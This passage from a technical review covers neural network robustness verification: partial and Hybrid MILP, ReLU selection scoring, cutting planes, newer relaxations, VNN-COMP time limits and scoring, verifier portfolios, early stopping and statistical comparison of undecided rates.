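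A MILP with K binary variables requires at most 2ᴷ linear programs, so partial MILP, which processes every unit, requires at most about N × 2ᴷ for a network of N units. Branch and bound runs one search per rival class, each with up to 2ᴺ cases. For the 500 ReLUs of the MNIST network 5×100 and K = 48, the highest setting on the fully connected networks, the limits are about 10¹⁷ linear programs for partial MILP and 10¹⁵¹ cases for branch and bound. Both methods stay far below these limits because MILP solvers and branch-and-bound verifiers discard most combinations early. On easy images, branch and bound can require less computation than partial MILP, which still has to process every unit, so Hybrid MILP runs α,β-CROWN first.

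Liao and colleagues measured what each exact ReLU adds by computing bounds for the third layer of the 5×100 network on one image at different values of K. The width is the average distance between a unit's lower and upper bounds.

| Exact ReLUs | Time | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 9 | 17.2 s | 1.40 |
| 21 | 47.6 s | 1.13 |
| 29 | 373 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

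With 21 exact ReLUs, the solver achieves 73% of the possible narrowing in 1.4% of the time. The next eight take almost eight times as long and narrow the bounds by only another 0.13. Solving time still grows exponentially, but the verifier can stop before it becomes too long.

Tight bounds on early layers also help later ones, because they shrink each triangle and make some ReLUs stable. In another test on 5×100, the third-layer bounds were much tighter when the second-layer bounds came from partial MILP instead of a linear program. This is the reason for spending time on thousands of intermediate units, even though their values don't directly decide the image.

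### Choosing which ReLUs to keep exact

A small K works only if the verifier chooses the right ReLUs. Ideally, it would choose them by improvement, which is how far the bound on the target unit falls when a given ReLU alone is made exact. Computing the improvements directly would require solving a separate MILP for each candidate. Solution-aware scoring instead estimates them all from the solution of a single linear program.

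The verifier relaxes every ReLU and maximises the target unit. The solution gives an input and an output for each ReLU, and the relaxed output may be higher than the true one. For a ReLU in the layer just before the target, connected to it with weight w, the score is

score = w × (relaxed output − ReLU(input)).

The score is how much the ReLU's slack adds to the target at that solution. If w is negative, a higher output would lower the target, so the solver uses the lowest output allowed, which is the true output, and the score is 0. For a lower bound, the same method works with the signs reversed.

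In the hand-worked network, the target is the score of the wrong class, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The linear program reaches its maximum of 2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, among other points. The scores there are:

| ReLU | Weight | Input | Relaxed output | True output | Score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
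| ReLU(−x₂) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second ReLU has a score of 0.5, but making it exact brings no improvement, because the solver can then move to x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the first ReLU has more slack and the total is still 2. If the solver had returned that point first, the scores would have been 1, 0 and 0, which clearly favour the first ReLU.

Liao and colleagues prove that the improvement is never negative and never greater than the score. A score of 0 therefore means that making only that ReLU exact would not change the bound. A high score does not guarantee a large improvement, as the second ReLU shows.

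For a ReLU two layers before the target, the calculation carries the correction through the layer in between. If making the ReLU exact would lower its output by 0.5, the input of each unit in the next layer changes by −0.5 times the connecting weight. In the LP solution, if the next unit has a positive weight into the target, its output is on the sloping upper edge of its triangle and changes by a fraction, u/(u − l), of the change in its input. If the weight is negative, the output follows the true ReLU, so it changes by the full amount when the input is well above zero and not at all when it is well below.

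Earlier scoring rules don't use this information. Two of them, BaB-SR and FSB, come from branch-and-bound verifiers, which use them to choose splits. They depend on weights and bounds but not on a particular solution, so they can underestimate the improvement as well as overestimate it. In one example with two negative weights c and d, the true improvement can reach cd/2 while the rule gives cd/4. A simpler rule, from a 2020 partial MILP method by Huang and colleagues, multiplies the size of the weight by the width of the input range. In the hand-worked network it gives 4, 2 and 2, so its scores don't show that the third ReLU is useless.

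On one image for the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, 10 ReLUs chosen by solution-aware scoring gave bounds as tight as 22 chosen by the FSB rule. In a similar comparison, 4 did as well as 24 chosen by Huang's rule. Each exact ReLU can double the work, so using fewer can reduce it greatly. Liao and colleagues show a larger gap to FSB on a second image, about a factor of three, and report similar patterns on others.

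The scores are less useful for deciding the order in which the solver splits the chosen ReLUs. With 45 exact ReLUs, the commercial solver Gurobi took 252 seconds using its own order and 448 seconds using the order given by the scores. The scores describe a single solution, while Gurobi can adapt its order to each branch.

### A limit on exact ReLUs instead of a time limit

Stopping a full MILP early can also save time, but its bounds narrowed only slowly on a late layer (the seventh) of a small MNIST network. Liao and colleagues ran partial MILP on the same layer, using the same bounds for the earlier layers.

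| Method | Time | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Partial MILP, 6 exact ReLUs | 20.9 s | 2.80 |
| Partial MILP, 8 exact ReLUs | 26.6 s | 2.69 |
| Full MILP, stopped early | 406.7 s | 2.80 |
| Full MILP, stopped later | 606.1 s | 2.74 |

Partial MILP reached the same precision in about a nineteenth of the time. With two more exact ReLUs, it was more precise after 27 seconds than the full MILP was after ten minutes. The full MILP would eventually be more precise, since its result is exact once it finishes, but it is far from finishing within these time limits.

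The description of this test has two small errors. The text attributes the 21-second result to 7 exact ReLUs, but the table gives 6. The text also says that the network has 500 hidden units, which matches 5×100, but 5×100 has only five hidden layers, so it has no seventh. A separate test on CNN-B-Adv, covering a single class score for one image, also favored partial MILP, which got closer to a proof than full MILP did and was more than ten times faster.

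Partial MILP also makes the undecided rate depend on K, the number of ReLUs it encodes exactly. If a run finishes without a proof, the image stays undecided even if hours remain, and more time helps only if the user also raises K.

### Undecided rates and running times

Liao and colleagues tested Hybrid MILP on the same 100 images per network as α,β-CROWN. They also tested Refined β-CROWN, which uses full MILPs to compute very precise bounds for units in the early layers and then runs branch and bound. The figures in brackets are mean running times per image.

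| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8×100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 50% (1,002 s) | not run | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | not run | 11% (417 s) |

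Across the six networks, Hybrid MILP leaves 65 of 600 images undecided, compared with 278 for α,β-CROWN with a 2,000-second time-out. On 8×200, Hybrid MILP shows that true robust accuracy on the sample is between 83% and 91%, while α,β-CROWN only narrows it to between 37% and 91%. The two verifiers do equally well on the easy CIFAR-10 ResNet because α,β-CROWN decides every image in the first stage.

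The largest reduction in the table is 46 percentage points, from 54% to 8% on 8×200. The paper's text gives a range of 9 to 43 points, and its abstract gives a maximum of 40. The 43-point figure matches the reduction on 8×100, so the range seems to omit 8×200 by mistake.

On 5×100, the first stage leaves 57 images undecided after a mean of 6.9 seconds. The second stage decides 44 of them and raises the mean to 46 seconds, which works out to about 90 seconds of added running time per verdict. The figure is 110 to 155 seconds on the other three small networks, 940 seconds on 6×500 and 3,700 seconds on CNN-B-Adv. The average over all six networks is about 440 seconds per verdict, compared with 54,800 seconds for raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds.

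Hybrid MILP loses its speed advantage on the largest network, CNN-B-Adv. Its second stage averages about half an hour on each of the 22 images it receives, so its overall mean time is slightly above that of α,β-CROWN with a 2,000-second time-out. Hybrid MILP still halves the number of undecided images there.

Difficult images can also slow partial MILP down on smaller networks. On the 6×500 network, α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness beyond ε = 0.0467 for one image, but partial MILP proved it up to 0.1054, assuming the printed value of 1.054 has a misplaced decimal point. At ε = 0.1, the small MILPs for this image took 44.6 seconds each on average, compared with 1.4 seconds at the usual ε of 0.035.

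The results for Refined β-CROWN show that precise early bounds account for much of the gain. On 5×100 it matches Hybrid MILP but takes twice as long. It does worse than Hybrid MILP on the eight-layer networks, where it has time to solve full MILPs for only some of the units. Liao and colleagues say that it does not scale beyond about 2,000 ReLUs, which rules out 6×500 and CNN-B-Adv. But they also reproduce a table from another source in which Refined β-CROWN verifies 27% of the images on CNN-B-Adv and plain β-CROWN verifies 46.5%. If the label in that table is right, Refined β-CROWN can run on CNN-B-Adv but does worse there than the method it is meant to improve.

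### How far these results carry over

The sample of 100 images per network is small. For Refined β-CROWN, Liao and colleagues also quote earlier results on the first 1,000 MNIST test images:

| Network | First 100 images | First 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 13% | 14.3% |
| 5×200 | 9% | 13.7% |
| 8×100 | 21% | 20.0% |
| 8×200 | 16% | 17.6% |

The hardware and time limits differed slightly, so sampling may not explain the whole difference, but a rate of 8% or 9% on 100 images could plausibly be several points higher on a larger set. The comparison between verifiers is more reliable because they ran on the same images, and most of the gaps with α,β-CROWN are too large to be due to chance. The one-point gap between Hybrid MILP and Refined β-CROWN on 5×200 is a difference of one image.

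The researchers also set the number of exact ReLUs by hand. On the fully connected networks, they used at least 48 for the second hidden layer, 21 for the third, 11 for the fourth and 6 for the fifth, with 14 for the class scores. The program can add as many as three more ReLUs that score above 0.01. These numbers roughly equalise the time spent on each hidden layer and keep the total time close to that of Refined β-CROWN. On CNN-B-Adv, the settings are 200 for the second layer, none for the third and between 45 and 300 for the class scores. A new network may therefore need its own settings. Using more exact ReLUs could lower the undecided rates further, as the researchers suggest for the 15% rate on 8×100.

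Running times are hard to compare because the two stages use different hardware. α,β-CROWN runs on a graphics card with thousands of parallel threads, and partial MILP uses 20 threads on an ordinary processor. A machine with a strong graphics card and a weak processor would favour α,β-CROWN, and one with a weak graphics card and a strong processor would favour Hybrid MILP. The tests cover only ReLU networks, though the researchers expect the method could handle other activation functions.

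### Cutting planes

Adding constraints to the relaxation also reduces slack, without making any ReLU exact. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that rules out some relaxed solutions but none that could be a real counterexample. GCP-CROWN, a method in the α,β-CROWN tool, takes cuts from a MILP solver and uses them in fast bound calculations on a graphics card. On large networks, the solver may not find any cuts before the time-out.

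BICCOS, developed by Zhou and colleagues, gets its cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose the search has proved that no counterexample exists when ReLUs 1 and 3 are both off. Any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them on, so the verifier can add

a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1,

where a is 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off. This rules out a relaxed solution with a₁ = a₃ = 0.4, for example.

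This cut doesn't help in the same search tree, because every other branch already has ReLU 1 or ReLU 3 on and so satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to strengthen the cut by dropping the condition that seems to have contributed least and repeating the proof. If ReLU 3 being off is enough to prove the case safe, the cut becomes a₃ = 1, which applies to the whole tree and removes a variable from every open case. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees with different splits before the main search, because a cut from one tree can help in another.

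On CNN-B-Adv with a 200-second limit, β-CROWN verified 47.5% of the images, GCP-CROWN 49.0% and BICCOS 54.5%. The upper bound on robustness was 65.0%, which left 17.5%, 16.0% and 10.5% of the images undecided. Without the solver's cuts, BICCOS left 12.5% undecided, so part of its gain came from combining those cuts with its own. On much larger networks for CIFAR-100, GCP-CROWN verified 119 of 200 images, no more than β-CROWN, and BICCOS verified 125.

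Liao and colleagues conclude that there is currently no alternative to partial MILP for hard images because other methods are more than ten times slower. The BICCOS result casts doubt on this for CNN-B-Adv. BICCOS left 10.5% of images undecided, close to Hybrid MILP's 11%, with a time limit of 200 seconds, which is less than half of Hybrid MILP's mean running time. The two studies used different image sets and machines, so they don't show which verifier is better. Liao and colleagues did not test BICCOS and could not run GCP-CROWN because they had no access to the commercial solver it needs. The main results for BICCOS do not include the five MNIST networks on which Hybrid MILP gains most.

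Clip-and-Verify, another addition to α,β-CROWN, uses linear constraints to tighten the bounds on units in intermediate layers. *Fit-LRP* (2026), a paper that extends this method, reports that Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of branch-and-bound cases by up to 96%. At best, the search needs one case where it previously needed 25, which has the same effect as making the time limit 25 times longer.

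### Newer relaxations

Shmuel and Katz use an idea similar to partial MILP, without citing Hybrid MILP. A relaxation that covers several units together is tighter than one that treats them separately, but computing it for every unit is slow. Their method computes this relaxation for only two or three units at a time, chosen with a rule adapted from branch and bound. They added the method to the verifier Marabou as a step before the usual search.

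With a time limit of 14,100 seconds, standard Marabou solved 202 of 344 robustness problems on MNIST networks and the new version solved 301, which cut the undecided share from 41% to 12.5%. Most of the gain came from one network with eight layers of 100 units, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On another network, the standard and new versions each solved 18 of 36. A third version, which applied joint relaxations to nearly all units, solved only 94 of the 344 problems because it was too slow. Unlike the tests of Hybrid MILP, these tests included activation functions other than the ReLU, such as the sigmoid.

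The largest recent gains are for perturbations limited by the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. The allowed images then form a ball. Most fast verifiers put a separate interval around each unit's value, which in effect encloses the ball in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or 100 times as far for a layer of 10,000 units.

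A 2025 method, SDP-CROWN, reduces this loss by also tracking a ball or ellipsoid around the values in each layer. It works well on networks trained to limit how much a small input change can affect the output. On other networks, the ellipsoid becomes too large to be useful, because each layer can stretch and rotate the true shape in ways the method cannot capture. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stretched and rotated shape itself as a constraint.

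They tested the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv with changes of length up to 32/255 and a 150-second limit for methods that use branch and bound. β-CROWN verified 12.5% of the images, BICCOS 13.5% and the new method 49%. The upper bound on the share that could be verified was 63.5%, so the undecided rates were 51%, 50% and 14.5%. Without branch and bound, the new method still verified 39.5%, in a mean time of 25 seconds. Extra cuts made almost no difference here, probably because the main problem was the shape of the relaxation.

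The gains are smaller for changes limited per pixel. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) add constraints on products of pairs of unit values. The semidefinite relaxation also uses such products, but it includes every pair and is very slow. The new method keeps at most 32 pairs per hidden layer. The researchers compared it with α,β-CROWN, limited to 120 seconds per property, on small networks trained to be easy to verify. Of the 14 comparisons in the main table with results for both methods, the new method verified more images in ten, the same number in three and fewer in one.

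The clearest gain was on an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, where undecided images fell from 9 to 1 out of 300. The new method's small advantage on CIFAR-10 may partly be due to extra time, since it took about 305 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN took about 120. In two further MNIST tests, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12 GB graphics card. The new method finished both but left about a quarter of the images undecided.

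Maleki and colleagues also combine methods, much as Hybrid MILP does, but for each rival class instead of each image. They try to rule out a class with a linear relaxation first, then with their own relaxation, and use the semidefinite one only if both fail. On a 500-ReLU MNIST network, the semidefinite relaxation alone verified 86.15% of the images, taking an average of 329 minutes per image. The fastest version of the combination verified the same share in an average of 45 minutes per image. It did not lower the undecided rate, which was 3.85% for both.

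## How competitions and studies set and spend the time budget

Researchers who test their own verifier can allow 10 seconds per image or 10,000. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, has to cap the total time because the organisers run every entrant on many benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 rules, under which an instance consists of one network, one property to check and one time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limits for its instances, and these limits can total at most six hours.

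### Six hours per benchmark

If all n instances in a benchmark have the same limit T, the rule means

T ≤ 21,600/n seconds.

A benchmark with 100 images can allow 216 seconds for each, and one with six instances can allow an hour. Many proposers go almost exactly to the cap:

| Benchmark | Instances | Limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 1,080 | 20 s | 21,600 s |
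| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 20,000 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 186 | 116 s | 21,576 s |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 21,600 s |

These limits depend more on the number of instances than on how long the problems take. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days to solve, and the 116-second limit is set so that all the instances fit into six hours. The short limit for the CORA benchmark, which covers three image datasets, was instead meant to encourage fast verification, since runs that last for days are often hard to justify.

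Start-up time matters when limits are this short. The verifier nnenum takes 0.9 seconds to start and NNV takes 14.2, which would use most of the 20 seconds that safeNLP allows. The organisers measure each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjust its limits accordingly.

### What the scoring rewards

A correct verdict earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong one costs 150 points, and a time-out, an error or "unknown" earns nothing. If a verifier's verdict is right with probability p, reporting it earns an average of

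10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

points. This is positive only if p is above 93.75%, so a less certain verifier does better to answer "unknown". NNV, whose proofs on CIFAR-100 were 90% correct in the organisers' rescoring, ended up with −1,140 points there. The penalty discourages careless verdicts but does not require soundness. A tool that is right 97% of the time would still gain about 5 points per verdict, and a wrong proof goes unpunished if no tool finds a counterexample.

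A verdict scores the same whenever it arrives within the time limit, because there is no time bonus. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe the same rule in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, so the bonus was already gone by then. Using the remaining time does not lower their score, so entrants have no reason to give up early on a hopeless instance.

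Counterexamples can affect a tool's score more than proofs do. On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 22 instances and nnenum proved 19, but α,β-CROWN found 131 counterexamples and nnenum found only 4, so their benchmark scores were 100 and 15, respectively.

Those scores are percentages of the best tool's points on the benchmark, and the final score is their sum. This gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. For the leading tool, an instance in a 12-instance benchmark is worth 90 times as much as one of the 1,080 in safeNLP. The percentages also don't show the undecided rate, because the best tool on a benchmark gets 100 even if it leaves a third of the instances unsolved.

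### How much remains unsolved

In 2025, the three benchmarks below had 200 instances each and a limit of 100 seconds. Tiny ImageNet is a dataset of photographs in 200 classes, and ViT is the benchmark with the two small vision transformers.

| Benchmark | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN | Unsolved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 57.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.5% | 48.5% |
| ViT | 37.5% | 58.5% |

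The α,β-CROWN team proposed all three and filtered out the easiest images first, so these are not shares of a whole test set.

The regular track consisted of the 16 benchmarks that at least half of the entrants voted for, with 2,699 instances in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the instances, including all of those in 12 benchmarks. The 124 it left unsolved (4.6%) all came from image classification: 71 from CIFAR-100, 27 from CORA, 25 from Tiny ImageNet and one from MetaRoom, a benchmark on camera movements.

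Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the July 2026 edition in Lisbon would use procedures similar to those of the previous few years. Ladner and colleagues describe one change, the 10⁻⁴ tolerance for counterexamples.

### The dispute over easy benchmarks

Liao and colleagues object that the competition favours instances that a verifier can solve within tens of seconds. The 12 fully solved benchmarks support this objection, as do the running times on ACAS Xu, where α,β-CROWN needed only about 8 seconds for several problems, including 6 seconds to start up.

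The proposal for another benchmark, Relusplitter, contains a related complaint that many existing instances are too easy or too hard to reveal differences between modern verifiers. The benchmark's program rewrites an existing network so that some stable ReLUs become unstable, which makes the network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. On the resulting benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN left 22% of the instances unsolved and the runner-up, PyRAT, left 65%.

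The main argument for short limits is that they reduce total running time. Under the six-hour rule, the regular track takes at most 96 hours per tool. With an hour for each of its 2,699 instances, it could take 16 weeks. The cap also leaves time for many kinds of problem, and in 2025 there were 25 benchmarks across both tracks, on subjects from power grids to malware. Every tool gets the same limits on cloud machines of equal cost, which is fairer than comparing published results with different time-outs.

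A longer limit might not change much for the verifiers that now lead the competition, since u(T) for α,β-CROWN changed little after 30 seconds. It would matter for slower methods that keep making progress. Hybrid MILP's second stage took about 70 seconds per image on the MNIST network 5×100, which would fit within 216 seconds. On CNN-B-Adv it took about half an hour per image, so a benchmark with limits that long could include only 12 images. The rules allow such a benchmark, but chance would strongly affect the result because each image would make up a twelfth of it.

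### An hour for every query

König and colleagues used a much longer limit in their study, 3,600 seconds per query. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), describes the study in full. The researchers collected 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks from earlier work, took 100 images for each, and ran five verifiers on CPUs and three on GPUs. The main results are for ε = 0.012, and the researchers repeated the tests at eight other radii. Altogether, the tests used about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

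They also ran each verifier with its default settings, as an ordinary user might, whereas competition entrants can tune their tools to each benchmark. According to the VNN-COMP website, proposers should generate instances from a random seed, so entrants know the networks and the type of property in advance, but not the exact images.

On the 25 MNIST networks with only ReLUs, the best GPU verifier, β-CROWN, left 10.1% of the 2,500 instances unsolved. Together, the three GPU verifiers solved 2,308, so running all three would reduce the unsolved share to 7.7%, but this can take up to three hours per instance instead of one.

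At the cloud prices that König used, a GPU machine cost about 47 times as much per hour as a CPU machine, so 77 seconds of GPU time cost about the same as an hour of CPU time. With the GPU limit cut to 77 seconds, the verifier BaDNB still solved 1,171 of the MNIST instances, down from 1,188. GPU verifiers were often still the cheapest choice, although some CPU verifiers solved instances that no GPU verifier could solve for the same money.

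### Splitting one budget between two verifiers

Two verifiers can split the time budget of one. König and colleagues calculated how many of 2,500 instances two CPU verifiers would solve with 1,800 seconds each, compared with one verifier given the full 3,600. The table gives the results.

| Networks | Best alone | Second alone | Both, half the time each | Any of the five, an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
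| MNIST | VeriNet, 1,799 | nnenum, 1,754 | 1,817 | 1,913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurify, 915 | VeriNet, 841 | 963 | 972 |

The split loses any instance that the best verifier solves only in its second half-hour, unless the other verifier solves it too. It gains the instances that the other verifier solves in half an hour but the best one can't solve at all. Few verdicts come late in a run, so the losses are small. On CIFAR-10, the split solved 48 more instances than Neurify alone and only nine fewer than all five verifiers with an hour each.

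The gain in practice could be smaller, because the researchers chose each pair by its results on these same instances, while a user would have to choose in advance. The CIFAR-10 result also doesn't show much about proofs, because 946 of the 972 solved instances were counterexamples. Most of the unsolved CIFAR-10 instances failed because the software could not process the network, which neither more time nor a split can fix.

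### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

The number of solved instances doesn't show which verifiers are worth combining, since two good ones may solve the same instances. König and colleagues therefore used two other measures. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in a set V solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is the number that nobody would solve without it:

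MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v).

Suppose there are five images. Verifier A solves images 1 to 4, B solves images 1 to 3, and C solves images 4 and 5. A solves the most images, but its marginal contribution is 0, because B and C together solve all five without it. B's is also 0, and C's is 1 because only C solves image 5.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, corrects for this. It adds the verifiers one at a time, counts how many new images each one brings, and averages over every possible order:

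| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The averages add up to 5, the number of images solved. A quicker way to calculate each average is to split the credit for each image equally among the verifiers that solve it. A shares each of its four images with one other verifier, so it gets 4 × ½ = 2.

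The GPU results on the MNIST ReLU networks follow the same pattern:

| Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 |

β-CROWN solved the most instances, but MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved every one of them. Someone who already runs both would gain nothing by adding β-CROWN. Someone choosing a single verifier should still pick it, and β-CROWN with MN-BaB solves 2,300 of the 2,308.

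Both measures depend on the other verifiers in the set and on the test conditions. At ε = 0.012, the five CPU verifiers had similar marginal contributions on these networks, between 16 and 26 instances. Over all nine radii, Marabou had the highest, with 784 instances that no other CPU verifier solved, because it did relatively well at large radii. VeriNet solved far more instances overall (15,800 against 9,457) but had a marginal contribution of only 411. Software support also affects the figures, as BaDNB scored lower because it could not process many of the MNIST networks, a limitation unrelated to its search method.

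### Ending runs that will time out

Another way to save time is to stop a run that seems likely to time out, as Kaulen, König and Hoos did. At each 10-second checkpoint, they ended the run if its estimated probability of timing out was above a threshold θ.

The estimate comes from a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, here 200. There is a separate forest for each checkpoint. Some of its inputs are fixed at the start of the run:

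- the lead of the highest class score over the second highest on the original image, and the same lead after the attack;
- the first bounds from the relaxation, and the improved bounds where the verifier computes them;
- the number of unstable ReLUs.

Others change during the search, such as the numbers of cases visited and still open, the share already proved safe, the depth of the tree, the current bounds and the time per batch of cases.

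Kaulen, König and Hoos used Shapley values here too, to measure how much each input affects the predictions. For α,β-CROWN, the numbers of cases and the current lower bound mattered most. The number of unstable ReLUs had little effect, although it limits how deep the tree can become. The researchers suspect that 600 seconds is too short to search the whole tree anyway.

If the forest fails to stop a run that will time out, it only wastes time, but if it stops a run that would have succeeded, the image becomes undecided. At θ = 0.99, among runs that lasted beyond the first checkpoint, the forest identified an average of 84% of the time-outs and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable runs.

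Adding up the results for α,β-CROWN on all eleven benchmarks shows the effect of the threshold:

| Threshold θ | GPU-hours | Verdicts lost | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| no early stopping | 326 | 0 | 23.1% |
| 0.99 | 71 | 17 | 23.3% |
| 0.9 | 49 | 41 | 23.6% |
| 0.5 | 35 | 160 | 25.2% |

At θ = 0.99, the method saves about 15 GPU-hours for each verdict it loses. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 saves only about 7 minutes for each additional verdict lost.

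Ten of the 17 lost verdicts come from one MNIST network, Conv Small. α,β-CROWN normally leaves one of the network's 980 images undecided, so the forest had almost no time-outs to learn from. Early stopping raised the number of undecided images from 1 to 11 and saved about a quarter of an hour. When the undecided rate is low, early stopping can save little time, and a few wrong predictions can multiply the rate.

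A simpler way to save time is to shorten the limit for every image. With a 10-second limit on the 500 problems of the Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN would use roughly 0.9 to 1.4 GPU-hours and lose 11 to 15 verdicts. Prediction-based early stopping with θ = 0.5 used 1.07 GPU-hours and lost only five.

Training each forest takes a fraction of a second, but the reported savings leave out the time needed to run the problems it learns from. The researchers simulated early stopping on runs they had already recorded, and trained each forest on four fifths of a benchmark's problems, all of which had run until they reached a verdict or the time limit. A user with 500 new images who ran 400 in full and applied the method to the last 100 would save about 13% of the total time, compared with the average of 64% reported for the tests. The method is worthwhile when the same network needs checking on many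 more images.

### Racing between networks

Someone who only wants to find the most robust of several networks doesn't need a verdict on every image. König describes a racing method that verifies all the networks one image at a time. After each round, it drops every network that has fewer verified images than the leader.

The order of the images matters because a network can drop out after a single image. König sorts the images separately for each network, starting with those with the smallest gap between the two highest class scores. These images are the most likely to have adversarial examples, so weak networks tend to fail early, and a network that passes them will probably do well on the rest.

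König tested this on 31 MNIST networks with VeriNet and 27 CIFAR-10 networks with α,β-CROWN, using 100 images per network and up to an hour per query:

| Networks | Every image | Racing with sorted images | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,381 hours | 12.8 hours | 108 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 558 hours | 13.2 hours | 42 times |

In both cases, racing chose the network with the most verified images. Without the sorting, it chose a worse one in all 200 trials with random orders on CIFAR-10. König also tried F-Race, which drops a network only when a statistical test shows that it is behind. F-Race took longer than racing with sorted images.

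The networks in these tests were unusually easy to separate. The verifier proved no images robust on 12 MNIST networks and 15 CIFAR-10 networks, so racing could drop them almost at once. Some of the other MNIST networks were robust on every image, so no network could score higher. Racing similar networks would probably save less time and be more likely to choose the wrong one.

Racing also counts an undecided image as falsified, so the winner is the network with the highest verified accuracy for that verifier and time limit. Between the two MNIST networks LP-CNN-A and Adv-CNN-A, this rule would favour LP-CNN-A, although the bounds of Tjeng and colleagues don't establish which is more robust. Racing can't provide undecided rates for the networks it drops, because it never finishes verifying their images.

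## When two undecided rates can be compared

König's racing method compares networks using one verifier, one time limit and one source of images. Rates from different papers seldom share all three. A different denominator or time limit can reverse a ranking, so both have to match before the rates can be compared. Even then, two rates can differ because of the images, the attack, the hardware, false proofs or the perturbation radius.

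### The same images, and enough of them

Most of the rates that Liao and colleagues report rest on 100 images per network. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a sample. If a share p of n randomly chosen images is undecided, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Hybrid MILP left 8% of images undecided on the MNIST network 5×200. The 95% Wilson interval for this rate has its centre at (0.08 + 0.0192)/1.0384 = 0.0955 and a half-width of 1.96 × √0.000832/1.0384 = 0.0544, so it runs from 4.1% to 15.0%. For the 13% left undecided on 5×100, the interval runs from 7.8% to 21.0%. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) fails when p is near zero. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with 0 undecided images out of 100, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

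On 5×200, Refined β-CROWN left 9% of the first 100 test images undecided (interval 4.8% to 16.2%), but 13.7% of the first 1,000 (11.7% to 16.0%). Chance could explain the gap, because if the true rate is 13.7%, a random sample of 100 has 9 or fewer undecided images about 11% of the time. The hardware and time-outs also differed slightly. Hybrid MILP left 8% of the same 100 images undecided, one image fewer than Refined β-CROWN. Comparing that 8% with the 13.7% would make the advantage look like almost 6 points.

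When two verifiers run on the same images, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Only the images that exactly one verifier decides help show which is better. On CNN-B-Adv, α,β-CROWN left 22% undecided after 30 seconds and Hybrid MILP left 11%. Their intervals overlap (15% to 31% and 6% to 19%), but Hybrid MILP starts with the same 30-second α,β-CROWN run and keeps its verdicts, so it decided eleven more images and lost none. It is therefore certain which verifier has the lower rate, but not how large the difference would be on other images.

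The exact McNemar test can compare the undecided rates of two verifiers that work independently. It treats each image that only one of them leaves undecided as a coin toss and computes how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. On 8×200, Hybrid MILP left 8 images undecided and Refined β-CROWN left 16. If all 8 were also among the 16, the split is 8 to 0, which would be strong evidence of a difference because a fair coin is that uneven only 0.8% of the time. If the two sets have no image in common, the split is 16 to 8 and the figure is 15%, which would be weak evidence. Liao and colleagues give only totals, so a reader would need the verdicts for each image to know how far the two sets overlap.

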